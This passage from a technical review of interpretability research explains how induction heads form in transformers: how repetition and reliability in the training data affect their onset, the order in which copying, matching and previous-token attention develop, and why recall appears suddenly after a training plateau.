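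To separate the effect of repetition from that of context size, they kept the set-up fixed and selected sequences so that between 30% and 100% of them contained at least one repeated pair. At 30%, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition made the rise clearly steeper, but its effect on the onset was not statistically significant. They conclude that the amount of text per update determines the onset and that repetition determines the slope.

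This is probably right as a first approximation, but the second half is less well supported than the first. Across the seven runs compared, more repetition tended to go with an earlier onset (rank correlation −0.64). With so few runs, a correlation of that size could be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real effect.

Two later experiments changed the amount of repetition more directly. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters. They identified the tokens in the training text that most engage the induction circuit, largely the continuations of repeated pairs, and multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Induction heads hardly formed with a weight of 0, but formed sooner and ended up stronger with weights of 2 and 4. Models with the ordinary weight of 1 typically had one induction head, while those with a weight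 of 4 often had three.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated how much each training sample from the period when induction heads emerge contributed to an induction head. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, code and strings of repeated gibberish. Removing these samples (at most 10% of the total) delayed the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had almost no effect.

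These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that repetition only changes the slope. If two curves bend at the same point, the steeper one still reaches any given score first, so scores compared partway through the rise will suggest faster formation whether the bend is earlier or the slope is steeper. To tell these apart, researchers would need to fit the location of the bend in the runs with altered data.

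Chen and colleagues also tested whether the abrupt transition depends on particular data arriving at the right time, and it doesn't seem to. Influential samples occurred evenly throughout the training text, and samples from earlier or later in training worked about as well when swapped into the transition. The induction score kept rising even when the model learned from only 5% of the samples during the transition. The models with deleted samples also ended with scores similar to those of the others. So the influential samples speed the process up, but the rest of the text contains enough repetition to complete it.

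### How much repetition is enough?

The idea that recall depends on clustered repetition comes from Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and labels, drawn from 1,623 character classes. In "bursty" sequences, the class of the final, unlabeled character appeared three times earlier. A second class also appeared three times, so the model couldn't succeed by giving the most common label. By changing the share of bursty sequences, they showed that burstiness favors learning from the context. Having many rare classes also helped, as did letting the meaning of a label change between sequences. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced these effects in a minimal attention-only network.

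Burstiness combines two properties that Aoyama and colleagues separate for ordinary sequences of tokens. Frequency, $f$, is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context. Reliability, $r$, is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. Take the sequence

> A B C D E F A B E F

Four of the ten tokens are repeats (the second A, B, E and F), so $f = 0.4$. Two of those four, A and E, are followed by the same token as the first time, so $r = 2/4 = 0.5$.

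They trained 60 models with a context size of 64 on artificial text that had the word-pair statistics of real web text but a chosen frequency and reliability. Induction heads formed on one side of a fairly sharp boundary:

$$r = 0.156\,f^{-0.378}$$

This puts the required reliability at about 0.89 if one token in a hundred is a repeat, about 0.37 if one in ten is, and 0.16 even if nine in ten are. No model trained with a reliability of 0.1 formed induction heads, however frequent the repeats were.

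Reliability therefore matters more than the number of repeated pairs. Induction heads form with $f = 0.1$ and $r = 0.5$ but not with $f = 0.5$ and $r = 0.1$, although 5% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases. A plausible reason is that a copying head in the second case would find an earlier occurrence at half of all positions but copy the wrong token at nine in ten of them.

The boundary shouldn't be applied directly to real text, though. In CC-100, measured over 64 tokens, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07, far below the boundary of about 0.30 for that frequency. Repeats in the artificial text occurred only in the second half of each sequence, but correcting for this lowers the boundary only to about 0.23. By this calculation, a model trained on CC-100 with a context size of 64 should not form induction heads, yet all three seeds in the table above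 did.

The most plausible explanation is that repetition in real text is uneven. The artificial text used the same rates for every token, and Aoyama and colleagues question whether that is a sensible imitation of language. In a real corpus, a name or an XML tag may be very reliable while most words are not. Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the influence on induction heads, and an average over the corpus would hide those samples.

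Reliability also differs widely between corpora. Over 1,024 tokens, it averages 0.14 in CC-100, 0.29 in FineWeb, 0.30 in Dolma and 0.54 in the Pile. Pythia was trained on the Pile and OLMo 1B on Dolma, which may partly explain why OLMo 1B took longer to develop strong induction heads. No one has tested this by training the same model on both corpora.

The same group also asked whether the structure of the text matters beyond repetition. They generated artificial languages in which they could switch three features:

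- **Local dependency:** whether the current token affects which token is likely to come next.
- **Categories:** whether tokens fall into groups whose members have similar continuations, somewhat like nouns and verbs.
- **Overall token frequencies:** whether they are uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian. In a Zipfian distribution, as in natural language, a few tokens are very common and most are rare.

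When frequency $f$ and reliability $r$ were both 0.1, no language produced induction heads. When both were 0.9, every language with local dependency did. Near the boundary, at $f = 0.1$ and $r = 0.3$, only the language with all the features of natural text (local dependency, categories and Zipfian frequencies) produced them. Categories and Zipfian frequencies therefore seem to help only when there is barely enough repetition.

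The finding on local dependency is less certain. Prefix-matching scores stayed low in models trained without local dependency, even when both rates were 0.9, but some of these models did well on copying and on recall itself. They may have used a different mechanism for recall, which Aoyama and colleagues did not identify.

### Does model size matter?

The formula omits model size because including it didn't improve the predictions. When Aoyama and colleagues included it, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.125. This is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. At the ends of that interval, a model 100 times larger would need about 45% fewer updates or 78% more.

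The evidence above 350 million parameters comes entirely from Pythia models, which all have the same batch and context size. Their public checkpoints are so widely spaced around the predicted onset that a difference of less than a factor of two could easily go unnoticed. Yin and Steinhardt saw the same timing in all seven Pythia sizes they studied, but they used even fewer checkpoints.

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, found instead that larger models learned to recall after far fewer training examples than smaller ones. They trained models of four sizes, from 212,000 to 10.7 million parameters, on two versions of a task in which the model had to resume one of several interleaved number sequences when that sequence's label reappeared.

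These runs differed in batch size as well as model size. In one version of the task, the smallest model had a batch size of 2,048 and the largest 640. In the other, the batch sizes were 8,192 and 512. A larger batch generally means more examples before the onset, so counting examples, as Daniels and colleagues did, put the small models at a disadvantage. If the exponent of 0.63 applied to this task too, batch size alone would make the smallest model need about twice as many examples as the largest in the first version and almost six times as many in the second.

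Counting updates rather than examples could reverse the order. In the second version, the smallest model processed 16 times as many examples per update as the largest, so it would need more updates only if it needed more than 16 times as many examples.

The smaller models also had higher learning rates, by a factor of about 11 in the first version and 5 in the second, which complicates matters further. Higher learning rates often speed up learning, so they may have offset some of the disadvantage from the larger batches. The fairest comparison is between the two largest models in the first version, with 2.4 and 10.7 million parameters, because their batch sizes (512 and 640) and learning rates were similar. If the larger one recalls clearly sooner, as the general trend suggests, batch size can't explain the difference.

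Both findings could be true even if size matters in the toy task. All the toy-task models were smaller than the smallest model used for the formula, and extra capacity may help a tiny model but make no difference above some size. The measures also differ. Daniels and colleagues recorded when the model's error fell below a threshold, which depends on both when recall starts and how quickly it improves. The two smallest Pythia models took much longer than the others to reach their plateau on Armeni and colleagues' word lists, so size can affect the later part of the learning curve in language models too.

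The results therefore do not clearly conflict. For language models with at least 50 million parameters, size has at most a moderate effect on when induction heads start to form. The effect of size in much smaller models is still unclear, and testing it would require training several sizes with the same batch size and learning rate.

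## In what order do the parts of the recall circuit form?

The induction circuit has three steps. The previous-token head records which token came before, and the induction head matches the cue against these records and copies the token it finds. A model needs all three to recall anything reliably, but it can learn them at different times.

In small models trained on artificial tasks, the copying weights develop first, then the matching weights, then the previous-token weights. In language models, attention to the previous token appears first, and matching appears at about the same time or soon after. These findings are probably compatible, because the strongest evidence from small models concerns weights, while most evidence from language models concerns attention.

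### Copying before attention

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings of 256 characters that mostly followed the letter statistics of Shakespeare. Each string also had a few trigger characters, each always followed by its own output character, which was picked at random for that string. If "q" was picked for the trigger "t", then "q" followed every "t" in the string. A model that recalls this pairing can predict the output with certainty from the trigger's second occurrence onward. Ordinary two-layer transformers predicted these outputs with 95% to 99% accuracy, compared with about 55% for one-layer transformers.

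Bietti and colleagues then simplified the model until each step of the circuit had a single trainable matrix. They treat each matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors:

$$W = \sum_{(i,j)} v_j u_i^{\top}$$

Multiplying $W$ by the vector $u_i$ gives roughly $v_j$, the vector paired with it. The other pairs contribute little because random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles to each other. With 128 entries, as in these models, the typical overlap between two of them is about 0.09, while a vector's overlap with itself is about 1. A working circuit needs these pairs:

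| Step | One half of the pair | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token attention | A position | The position just before it |
| Matching | A cue | A note of the same token |
| Copying | The attended token | A prediction of that token |

A recall probe measures how many of these pairs a matrix has stored. It feeds in one half of each pair and counts how often the correct match gets the highest score. It can show that one matrix has learned its part while the model as a whole still predicts badly.

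In the main experiment, Bietti and colleagues held some matrices at their random starting values until update 300 while the others trained. The two attention matrices learned nothing while the copying matrix was frozen, but the copying matrix still learned the right pairs while both attention matrices were frozen, although accuracy stayed low. The matching matrix was also easier to learn with the previous-token matrix frozen than the previous-token matrix was with the matching matrix frozen. The order isn't strict, though, because the two attention matrices seemed to learn better together than separately.

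The previous-token matrix also learned the first 64 positions much faster than later ones, probably because the circuit needs only one good record of each trigger, and a trigger usually first occurs early in the string.

Freezing some matrices shows which steps can develop without the others, but not necessarily the order in which they form in normal training. When Bietti and colleagues trained all the matrices together, though, the copying probe again improved quickly at first, while recall took much longer. They think the slower attention matrices caused the delay.

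### How a model can learn to copy before it knows where to look

At the start of training, a head spreads its attention almost evenly, so the copying matrix receives an average of all the tokens so far. The matrix can learn even from this blurred average because the right answer is always part of it.

In an input like "a 2 c 1 a", with two different values drawn from ten equally likely digits, each of the five tokens gets a fifth of the attention. When the answer is 2, the digit 2 makes up 20% of the average. Over all inputs it makes up only 4%, because it appears in just one input in five. Each of the other digits makes up about 2.2% when the answer is 2, instead of 4%, because the 2 already fills one of the two value positions. The letters' shares don't change.

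Gradient descent picks up exactly this kind of difference. If all answers are equally common and the model starts by giving each the same probability, Bietti and colleagues' formula for the first update to the copying matrix becomes

$$\Delta W \propto \sum_k v_k\,(\mu_k - \mu)^{\top}$$

where $v_k$ is the output vector for answer $k$, $\mu_k$ is the average input when $k$ is the right answer, and $\mu$ is the average over all inputs. For the answer 2, the difference $\mu_k - \mu$ is +0.16 for the digit 2, about −0.018 for every other digit and zero for the letters. The update therefore links a 2 in the input to a prediction of 2, which is what copying requires.

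The resulting model still can't match the cue to its digit. It raises the scores of both 2 and 1 and is right about half the time, so the copying probe can be nearly perfect while accuracy is poor.

This also explains why the attention matrices learned nothing when the copying matrix was frozen. Attending more to the 2 lowers the loss only if it makes the model more likely to predict 2, and it doesn't do that until copying works.

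Bietti and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting, that three gradient steps can build the whole circuit, with one step each for copying, matching and previous-token attention, in that order. The proof shows that this order works, but it doesn't show that ordinary training has to follow it.

### A circuit with three parameters

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Tiberiu Muşat and colleagues derived the order for a simplified transformer with two attention layers, in which all three steps can develop at once. The input is a list of $N$ items with labels, followed by one of the items as the cue. The items and labels are random vectors.

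A model of this kind has $28D^2$ weights if the vectors have $D$ entries, so 280,000 weights for $D = 100$. Muşat and colleagues prove that its training can be described with only 19 numbers, whatever the size of the model or the list. This requires that all weights start at zero, that each update uses the average over all possible data, and that no direction in the data is special. In practice, only three of the 19 numbers grew large:

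- $\alpha$ controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it.
- $\beta$ controls how strongly the cue attends to the label whose note matches it.
- $\gamma$ controls how strongly the model outputs the label it attends to.

When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the circuit formed in much the same way and slightly sooner. The other 16 therefore do not need to change for the circuit to form.

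For the model with three parameters, they prove that $\gamma$ always reaches 1/2 first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. The time to reach 1/2 grows in proportion to $N$ for $\gamma$ and to $N^2$ for $\beta$ and $\alpha$. Doubling the length of the list therefore roughly doubles the time until copying emerges and quadruples the time until the whole circuit is in place. Emergence times in their experiments followed the same quadratic curve.

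Copying forms first, for the reason given above. It takes longer to form when the lists are longer, because the right label makes up a smaller share of the average.

Matching can start before a previous-token head has formed because even an untrained first layer leaves a faint note about earlier tokens at each position. An untrained head attends equally to every token up to and including its own position, so its note is their average. In "a 2 c 1", the note at the 2 is half a, and the note at the 1 is a quarter a and a quarter c. If the cue is a, the note at the 2 contains more of it, and if the cue is c, only the note at the 1 contains any. The right label therefore already matches the cue slightly better than the wrong one. In a long list, the note and the attention to the right label are both diluted by a factor of about $N$. This makes the signal very weak, so matching takes time proportional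 to $N^2$.

Once copying and matching have formed, a sharper note of the previous item directly improves the prediction. The gradient on $\alpha$ is then strong, so attention to the previous item develops quickly.

The proof assumes that the cue always comes from the last pair and that all the input vectors are exactly at right angles to each other. Neither is true of text. It is still good evidence that plain gradient descent produces the order without an outside schedule.

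### Weights can change before attention does

Reddy's experiments in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* seem to contradict this order. Reddy trained a two-layer network on lists of eight labeled items. In all six runs, attention to the previous token in the first layer and attention to the correct label in the second layer appeared together, right when accuracy jumped.

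Before the jump, the network slowly learned to guess one of the eight labels in the list instead of one of the 32 possible labels. During this phase, the cue attended to the labels in general. The jump doesn't require this step. When Reddy built a three-parameter model of the circuit and removed the parameter that lets the cue favor labels over items, both attention patterns still appeared abruptly.

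Reddy traces the jump to three nested logits, which the network learns in sequence. Logits are scores before the model turns them into probabilities or attention weights. They are nested because the first layer's attention determines what the second layer can match, and the second layer's attention determines what the final classifier can use. According to Muşat and colleagues, Reddy's three parameters correspond exactly to their $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

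The parameters can grow one after another and the attention patterns still appear together, because the matching weights have little visible effect until the notes are good. Suppose there are eight pairs in Muşat and colleagues' model and the cue comes from the last one. With an untrained first layer, the cued item makes up only a sixteenth of the note at its label. Even if $\beta$ had reached 5, ten times the threshold for emergence, the cue would attend to the right label only $e^{5/16} \approx 1.4$ times as much as to each of the others. With a perfect note, the same $\beta$ would make the ratio $e^5 \approx 148$.

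The prefix-matching score can hide the order in which the parts form, because it measures attention. An induction head that depends on a previous-token head can't score highly until that head supplies information about the preceding token, however far the induction head's own weights have developed. A researcher who plots only attention will therefore see the previous-token head form first, or both heads form together, even if the matching weights started developing earlier.

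Attention patterns also sometimes show previous-token behavior developing late. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes a two-layer model that learned a related task in three phases. The model first ignored the context. It then attended to the labels but not to their items, and reached about 75% accuracy. Attention that joins each item to its label, much as a previous-token head does, appeared only in the last phase.

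### Which part holds up the rest?

The order in which the steps form doesn't show which one makes recall take so long to learn. To find out, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a method they call clamping. At every update, they overwrote some of the model's internal values so that one step of the circuit worked perfectly from the start, and let the model learn the rest.

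Singh and colleagues gave their two-layer model two handwritten characters with labels, then one of the characters again, and the task was to predict that character's label. There were 50 characters and five labels, and the pairings changed from one sequence to the next. Without clamping, the model soon reached 50% accuracy by choosing between the two labels in the sequence. Accuracy stayed there for a while, then rose to 99.99%. For the clamping experiments, the researchers kept only one head active in the second layer.

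| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 updates |
| Attention to the previous token | Writing the note, matching, copying | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching, copying | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 updates |
| Copying | The previous-token step, matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 updates |
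| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smoothly, with no plateau |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to smoothly |

The delay comes from having to learn several steps that depend on each other. Each step is fairly quick to learn when the others already work. Singh and colleagues compare this to fitting a product of three numbers that all start small, where increasing one has little effect until the others have grown too.

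Supplying perfect attention to the previous token made little difference, although people often describe the previous-token head as the missing part of the circuit. One reason may be that the lists had only two pairs. In such a short sequence, an untrained first layer already gives a usable note, so perfect attention adds less than it would in a longer one. Supplying the whole step, including a clean copy of the note, helped much more. This is consistent with Olsson and colleagues' blended keys, which also made the transition happen earlier.

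The result for copying is harder to reconcile with the idea that copying comes first. If a model learns to copy early and easily, supplying that step shouldn't save much time, but it seems to have helped at least as much as supplying the whole previous-token step. Copying probably starts to form first but isn't the first part to finish. A model at 50% accuracy has learned to favor labels it has seen, but it may need much stronger copying weights to give one label nearly all the probability.

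Which step is slowest also depends on the data. Singh and colleagues found that adding character classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding labels made copying take much longer to learn without slowing matching. Both changes delayed recall. Bietti and colleagues found that recall also came later when any character could be a trigger, probably because the attention matrices had more cues to store, and when triggers were few or rare, probably because the copying matrix saw fewer examples. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not test this.

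Li made one step harder to learn, instead of supplying it by clamping. In two-layer models that learn a separate vector for each position, the easiest way to attend one position back relies on an asymmetry in the attention weights. Li penalized that asymmetry. All the models still learned to recall, but they needed 1,740 updates on average instead of 600. In models that encode position by rotating vectors, as Pythia partly does, similar penalties slowed formation by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.7. So previous-token attention can delay the whole circuit if it is hard enough to learn, even though supplying it in advance didn't help much in Singh and colleagues' task. The penalties may also have made matching harder, in which case the previous-token head accounts for only part of the delay.

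In a model with many heads, even a single step of the circuit doesn't form at one time. Singh and colleagues found that, with all eight second-layer heads active, several became induction heads of different strengths and drew on overlapping combinations of three previous-token heads. Any one of the second-layer heads could learn the task alone, but more slowly than all eight together.

### The order in a small language model

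In these artificial tasks, information about the previous token is useful only as part of recall. In ordinary text it also helps to predict common phrases, since "of the" and "in the" tend to be followed by different words. Training can therefore favor previous-token heads before a language model can recall anything.

This seems to be what happens in a model that several groups of researchers have studied closely. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile. They divided its training into stages at the points where an estimate of the model's complexity levelled off. The stages that matter for the circuit are these:

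| Updates | What changed |
|---|---|
| 900–6,500 | The future previous-token and induction heads began to read from and write to the same parts of the running vectors. Some first-layer heads attended slightly more to the previous token, and the model learned common phrases. |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention to the previous token rose in the two first-layer heads that later formed part of the circuit. |
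| 8,500–17,000 | It kept rising, and prefix-matching scores rose in two second-layer heads. The model began to benefit much more from context. |

In this case, previous-token attention developed about 2,000 updates before matching. Training runs with other random seeds went through similar stages. Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that the order is universal, and a model with other data or another architecture might develop differently.

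As in the toy models, the weights connecting the heads changed well before either attention pattern was strong. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) tracks this connection in the same model with a score for how well the induction heads' key weights line up with what the previous-token heads write. The score rose gradually from about update 2,000 and more steeply from about 8,500, while most of the change in prefix matching came only after 8,500. But the score depends on both heads, so it can't show whether the matching weights developed before the previous-token weights.

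The heads also didn't start out with these roles. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked the complexity of each head's weights in a 16-head model and found that the curves looked alike at first and then diverged by type. At update 8,500, the heads that would become previous-token and induction heads were still helping to predict simple, common phrases. The two induction heads then took on in-context learning at different times, and one of them became more specialized in code and punctuation.

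If later parts of the circuit depend on earlier ones, examples of repetition should help more once the earlier parts have formed. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, tested this in a small language model by giving repeated pairs more weight for part of the training. The extra weight sped up the formation of induction heads significantly more when applied just as the circuit began to form than when applied earlier. This would be expected if the model at first lacked most of what matching depends on, but the result doesn't show which missing part made the earlier examples less useful.

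### The order in Pythia

Li followed the circuit through 22 public checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and 410M. Li found the strongest previous-token head in the finished model and traced it back through training. At 0.5 billion tokens, the head had almost no preference for the previous token. On a scale where 1 means that all its attention goes to that token, it scored 0.37 at update 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and 0.95 at update 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens). The score at update 512 was the same in both models.

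Prefix matching, the benefit from a repeated sequence, and the alignment between the two kinds of head all followed between 1 and 4 billion tokens. Li also describes previous-token attention as jumping first, which agrees with the small language model, but the lead is so short that the checkpoints are almost too far apart to show it.

In Pythia, most of the previous-token head's development happens between the checkpoints at updates 512 and 1,000. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, prefix matching began to rise about 30% later than previous-token attention (update 8,500 versus 6,500). If the same proportion held in Pythia and previous-token attention began to rise at update 512, prefix matching would begin to rise at about update 670. Both would be well developed by the next checkpoint, so they would seem to have formed together. The Pythia checkpoints therefore show only that the two formed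 within about a billion tokens of each other, which is consistent with every order that the toy models suggest.

There is less evidence on copying. Li's history includes no separate measure of the copying weights, and in the small model that Aoyama and colleagues plotted, copying and prefix matching changed at about the same time. The toy result could still hold, because a rough ability to copy could exist well before an induction head scores highly for copying. Words in real text tend to recur, so a head that attends evenly to everything could learn to raise the probability of any word that has already appeared, as in the digit example.

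Lee and colleagues report a possible sign of the circuit this early in Pythia. They estimated how much giving extra weight to one token in training would change the loss on another. Among tokens that complete a repeated pair, this influence changed direction at about update 128, or 0.27 billion tokens into training. They connect the change to the start of the induction circuit and cite Tigges and colleagues for the timing, but the induction heads in that study emerged after roughly eight times as much training. The early change could come from a crude form of copying that doesn't yet use the cue. It could also be unrelated to the circuit, since tokens that complete repeated pairs may have other things in common.

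Results from toy models and language models agree most closely that the parts depend on each other and that most of the visible change happens within a short period. They differ on when previous-token attention develops. This difference may be partly real, and not just an effect of the measures, because previous-token attention helps on the toy tasks only once the rest of the circuit can use it, but helps on ordinary text from early on.

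Knowing the order in which the parts form isn't enough to predict which heads will take part. In a test planned in advance, Li found that the weights of Pythia's future previous-token head did not stand out before the circuit formed. In the finished models, this head is among those whose weights depend most strongly on whether the head looks back or forward. At update 512, when it already directed 37% of its attention to the previous token, it still ranked in the bottom 4% of heads on that measure. By update 1,000 it was in the top 10%. In Singh and colleagues' toy model, the second-layer head that learned fastest on its own was also the first to emerge in the full model, so the random starting weights may favor certain heads. But the second head to emerge had been the third slowest on its own, which suggests that interactions between heads matter too. *Embryology of a Language Model* compares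 four training runs in which overall development was very similar, but different heads took on these roles in each run.

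## Why does recall appear suddenly after a plateau?

The steps of the recall circuit depend on each other, so progress on one makes the others easier to learn. This alone can make recall seem to appear suddenly after a long plateau, because learning starts very slowly and then speeds up.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) puts this idea into equations and uses them to predict how the plateau's length depends on the data. Sparse attention is attention concentrated on a few tokens, as in both heads of the induction circuit.

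### A toy model with two unknowns

Their simplest task is a form of linear regression. The input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$ with $d$ entries each, and the right answer depends only on the last one: $y^* = W^* x_T$, where $W^*$ is a fixed matrix. The model has to learn which position matters and what to do with the vector it finds there. Its output is

$$y = W\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t x_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{a_t}}{\sum_s e^{a_s}}$$

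Each position has its own trainable score $a_t$, so attention depends only on position and there is no cue to match. This makes the task closer to learning a previous-token head than to learning the whole recall circuit.

Training starts with equal scores and $W = 0$. The useless positions all keep the same score as each other, and $W$ moves straight towards $W^*$. Two numbers are therefore enough to describe the whole of training. The first, $w$, measures how far $W$ has moved in the direction of $W^*$. It starts at 0 and should end at $\sqrt d$. The second, $\Delta a$, is the gap between the score of the useful position and the score of the others. The attention on the useful position is

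$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+(T-1)e^{-\Delta a}}$$

which is $1/T$ at the start. For gradient descent with very small steps, the two numbers change as follows:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1}{d}\left[\alpha(\sqrt d-\alpha w) - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{T-1}\,w\right]$$

$$\frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,w}{d}\left[(\sqrt d-\alpha w) + \frac{1-\alpha}{T-1}\,w\right]$$

The first term in each square bracket comes from the useful vector, and the second comes from the other $T-1$ vectors and is small. In the equation for $w$, the useful term contains the factor $\alpha$, so with 512 vectors $w$ initially learns at about 1/512 of the speed it would have with perfect attention. Every term in the equation for $\Delta a$ contains the factor $w$, so attention doesn't change until $W$ has begun to learn. Copying has to come first in much the same way in the toy models of the recall circuit.

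### How long the plateau lasts

Near the start of training, when $T$ and $d$ are large, the equations simplify to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda(1+\Delta a), \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \lambda w, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt d\,T}$$

and the solution that starts from zero is

$$w = \sinh(\lambda t), \qquad \Delta a = \cosh(\lambda t) - 1$$

At first, $w$ grows in proportion to $t$ but $\Delta a$ only in proportion to $t^2$. Putting both into the loss gives $L \approx \tfrac12\left(1-\lambda\sinh(2\lambda t)\right)$, so the time it takes the loss to fall by a fraction $\varepsilon$ is

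$$t_\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\right) \approx \frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\left(2\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\right)$$

Apart from the logarithm, the length of the plateau is proportional to $T\sqrt d$. In simulations, Zucchet and colleagues measured the time until the loss had fallen by 80% and found exponents of 0.99 for $T$ and 0.49 for $d$, close to the predicted 1 and 0.5. Doubling the sequence length $T$ therefore doubles the plateau, while doubling $d$, the number of entries in each vector, lengthens it by only about 40%.

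The simplified equations give the right scaling but the wrong length. For $T = 512$ and $d = 64$, they predict a plateau of about 18,000 units of time, and the power law fitted to the simulations gives about 5,600. They overestimate because attention grows exponentially with $\Delta a$, which a linear approximation leaves out. Keeping the exponential, and dropping only the terms that stay small during the plateau, gives $dw/dt = \lambda e^{\Delta a}$ and $d\Delta a/dt = \lambda w e^{\Delta a}$. It follows that $\Delta a = w^2/2$, and that the plateau ends at about

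$$t = \sqrt d\,T\int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\,dw = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\sqrt d\,T \approx 1.25\,\sqrt d\,T$$

For the same example this is about 5,100, within 10% of the fitted value. The approximation also shows how little there is to see before the end:

| Share of the plateau elapsed | $w$ (should reach 8) | $\Delta a$ | Attention on the useful vector | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
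| 50% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 1.64 | 1.35 | 0.75% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 2.58 | 3.32 | 5% | 3% |

Nothing special happens to trigger the jump. The same equations hold throughout, with the same data and the same learning rate.

### From the toy model to recall

Real transformers trained on a slightly harder version of the regression task had the same flat start and sharp drop, but the exponents differed from the theory's. With two layers and four heads, the plateau grew as $d^{1.29}\,T^{0.80}$. Much of the difference comes from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a one-layer model, the exponent for $T$ was 1.07 with plain gradient descent and 0.57 with Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Adam was also up to almost 100 times faster on the hardest versions of the task. The theory therefore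 predicts what lengthens the plateau better than it predicts by how much.

For recall itself, they used lists of key–value pairs followed by a cue, such as

> Y I   A X   U R   Z Y   C A   Z

where the right answer is Y. Keys and values came from the same pool of tokens, and the model was a four-layer transformer. The number of updates before it reached 5% accuracy closely followed

$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.55\,N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

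Doubling the vocabulary makes the plateau 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs makes it about 4.8 times as long. For a vocabulary of 256 tokens, the formula gives a plateau of about 22,000 updates with 16 pairs and 107,000 with 32.

Recall needs two sparse attention patterns, one from each value to its key (in the third layer) and one from the cue to the right value (in the fourth). In a run with 32 pairs, both patterns sharpened at the same time, and accuracy rose with them in a single jump. The weights behind the two patterns may still have started to develop at different times.

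Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent for the number of pairs is so high (2.25) because the model has to learn both patterns jointly, and each adds to the exponent. The proof in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* supports this, since the time to form the whole circuit in its setting grows with the square of the number of pairs, but it assumes plain gradient descent. With Adam, a single pattern in the regression task added at most about 0.8 to the exponent, so two would add at most about 1.6, well short of 2.25.

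The 5% threshold might account for some of the gap. A model that has only learned to pick a listed value at random is right $1/N_{\text{pairs}}$ of the time, which is more than 5% for lists of fewer than 20 pairs. The measured plateau could therefore end when the model learns to guess among the listed values for short lists, but only when it begins to match the cue for long ones. Since guessing is learned much sooner, fitting short and long lists together would make the curve too steep. Refitting the data with a higher threshold would show whether this affects the slope.

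The exponent for vocabulary size is lower than the one for $d$ in the regression task, where the model had to learn an arbitrary matrix. Zucchet and colleagues think the recall task needs less of this learning because the connections that carry each token's vector past a layer unchanged already do most of the copying to the output.

### Repetition shortens the plateau

If the delay comes from the useful token's small initial weight, repeating that token should shorten the delay. When the token appears $B$ times in a sequence, uniform attention gives it a total weight of $B/T$ instead of $1/T$, and the predicted plateau shrinks by a factor of $B$. The fitted exponent for $B$ in the toy model was −0.99, very close to the predicted −1.

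Repetition across training sequences works differently. Suppose one particular vector takes the useful position with probability $p$, and the vector there is otherwise random. The model learns early what $W^*$ does to the frequent vector. This gives it a reason to attend to the useful position, and the extra attention then speeds up learning for all other vectors. The plateau is now proportional to

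$$\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{\sqrt{p^2 d+(1-p)^2}}$$

With $d = 64$, a vector that appears 10% of the time shortens the plateau by 17%, and one that appears half the time shortens it by three quarters. The plateau is shorter even on test sequences without the frequent vector.

Both kinds of repetition helped in the recall task too. Recall emerged up to about four times sooner when the cue's pairing could appear several times in a list, and about twice as soon when two tokens served as cues more often than the rest. Zucchet and colleagues measured both gains on lists without any repetition. The first result could explain why Chan, Santoro and colleagues found that bursty sequences favor learning from context. It also fits the evidence that repetition in natural text makes induction heads strengthen faster.

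But repetition can also teach the wrong rule. If the cue's pairing occurs two or more times, the model can answer with the most frequent value in the list and ignore the cue. With too much repetition, the models learned the training lists even faster but did badly on lists without repeats. In some runs, test accuracy began to rise late in training, probably because a few training lists still had no repeats and rewarded the general rule.

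### Progress during the plateau

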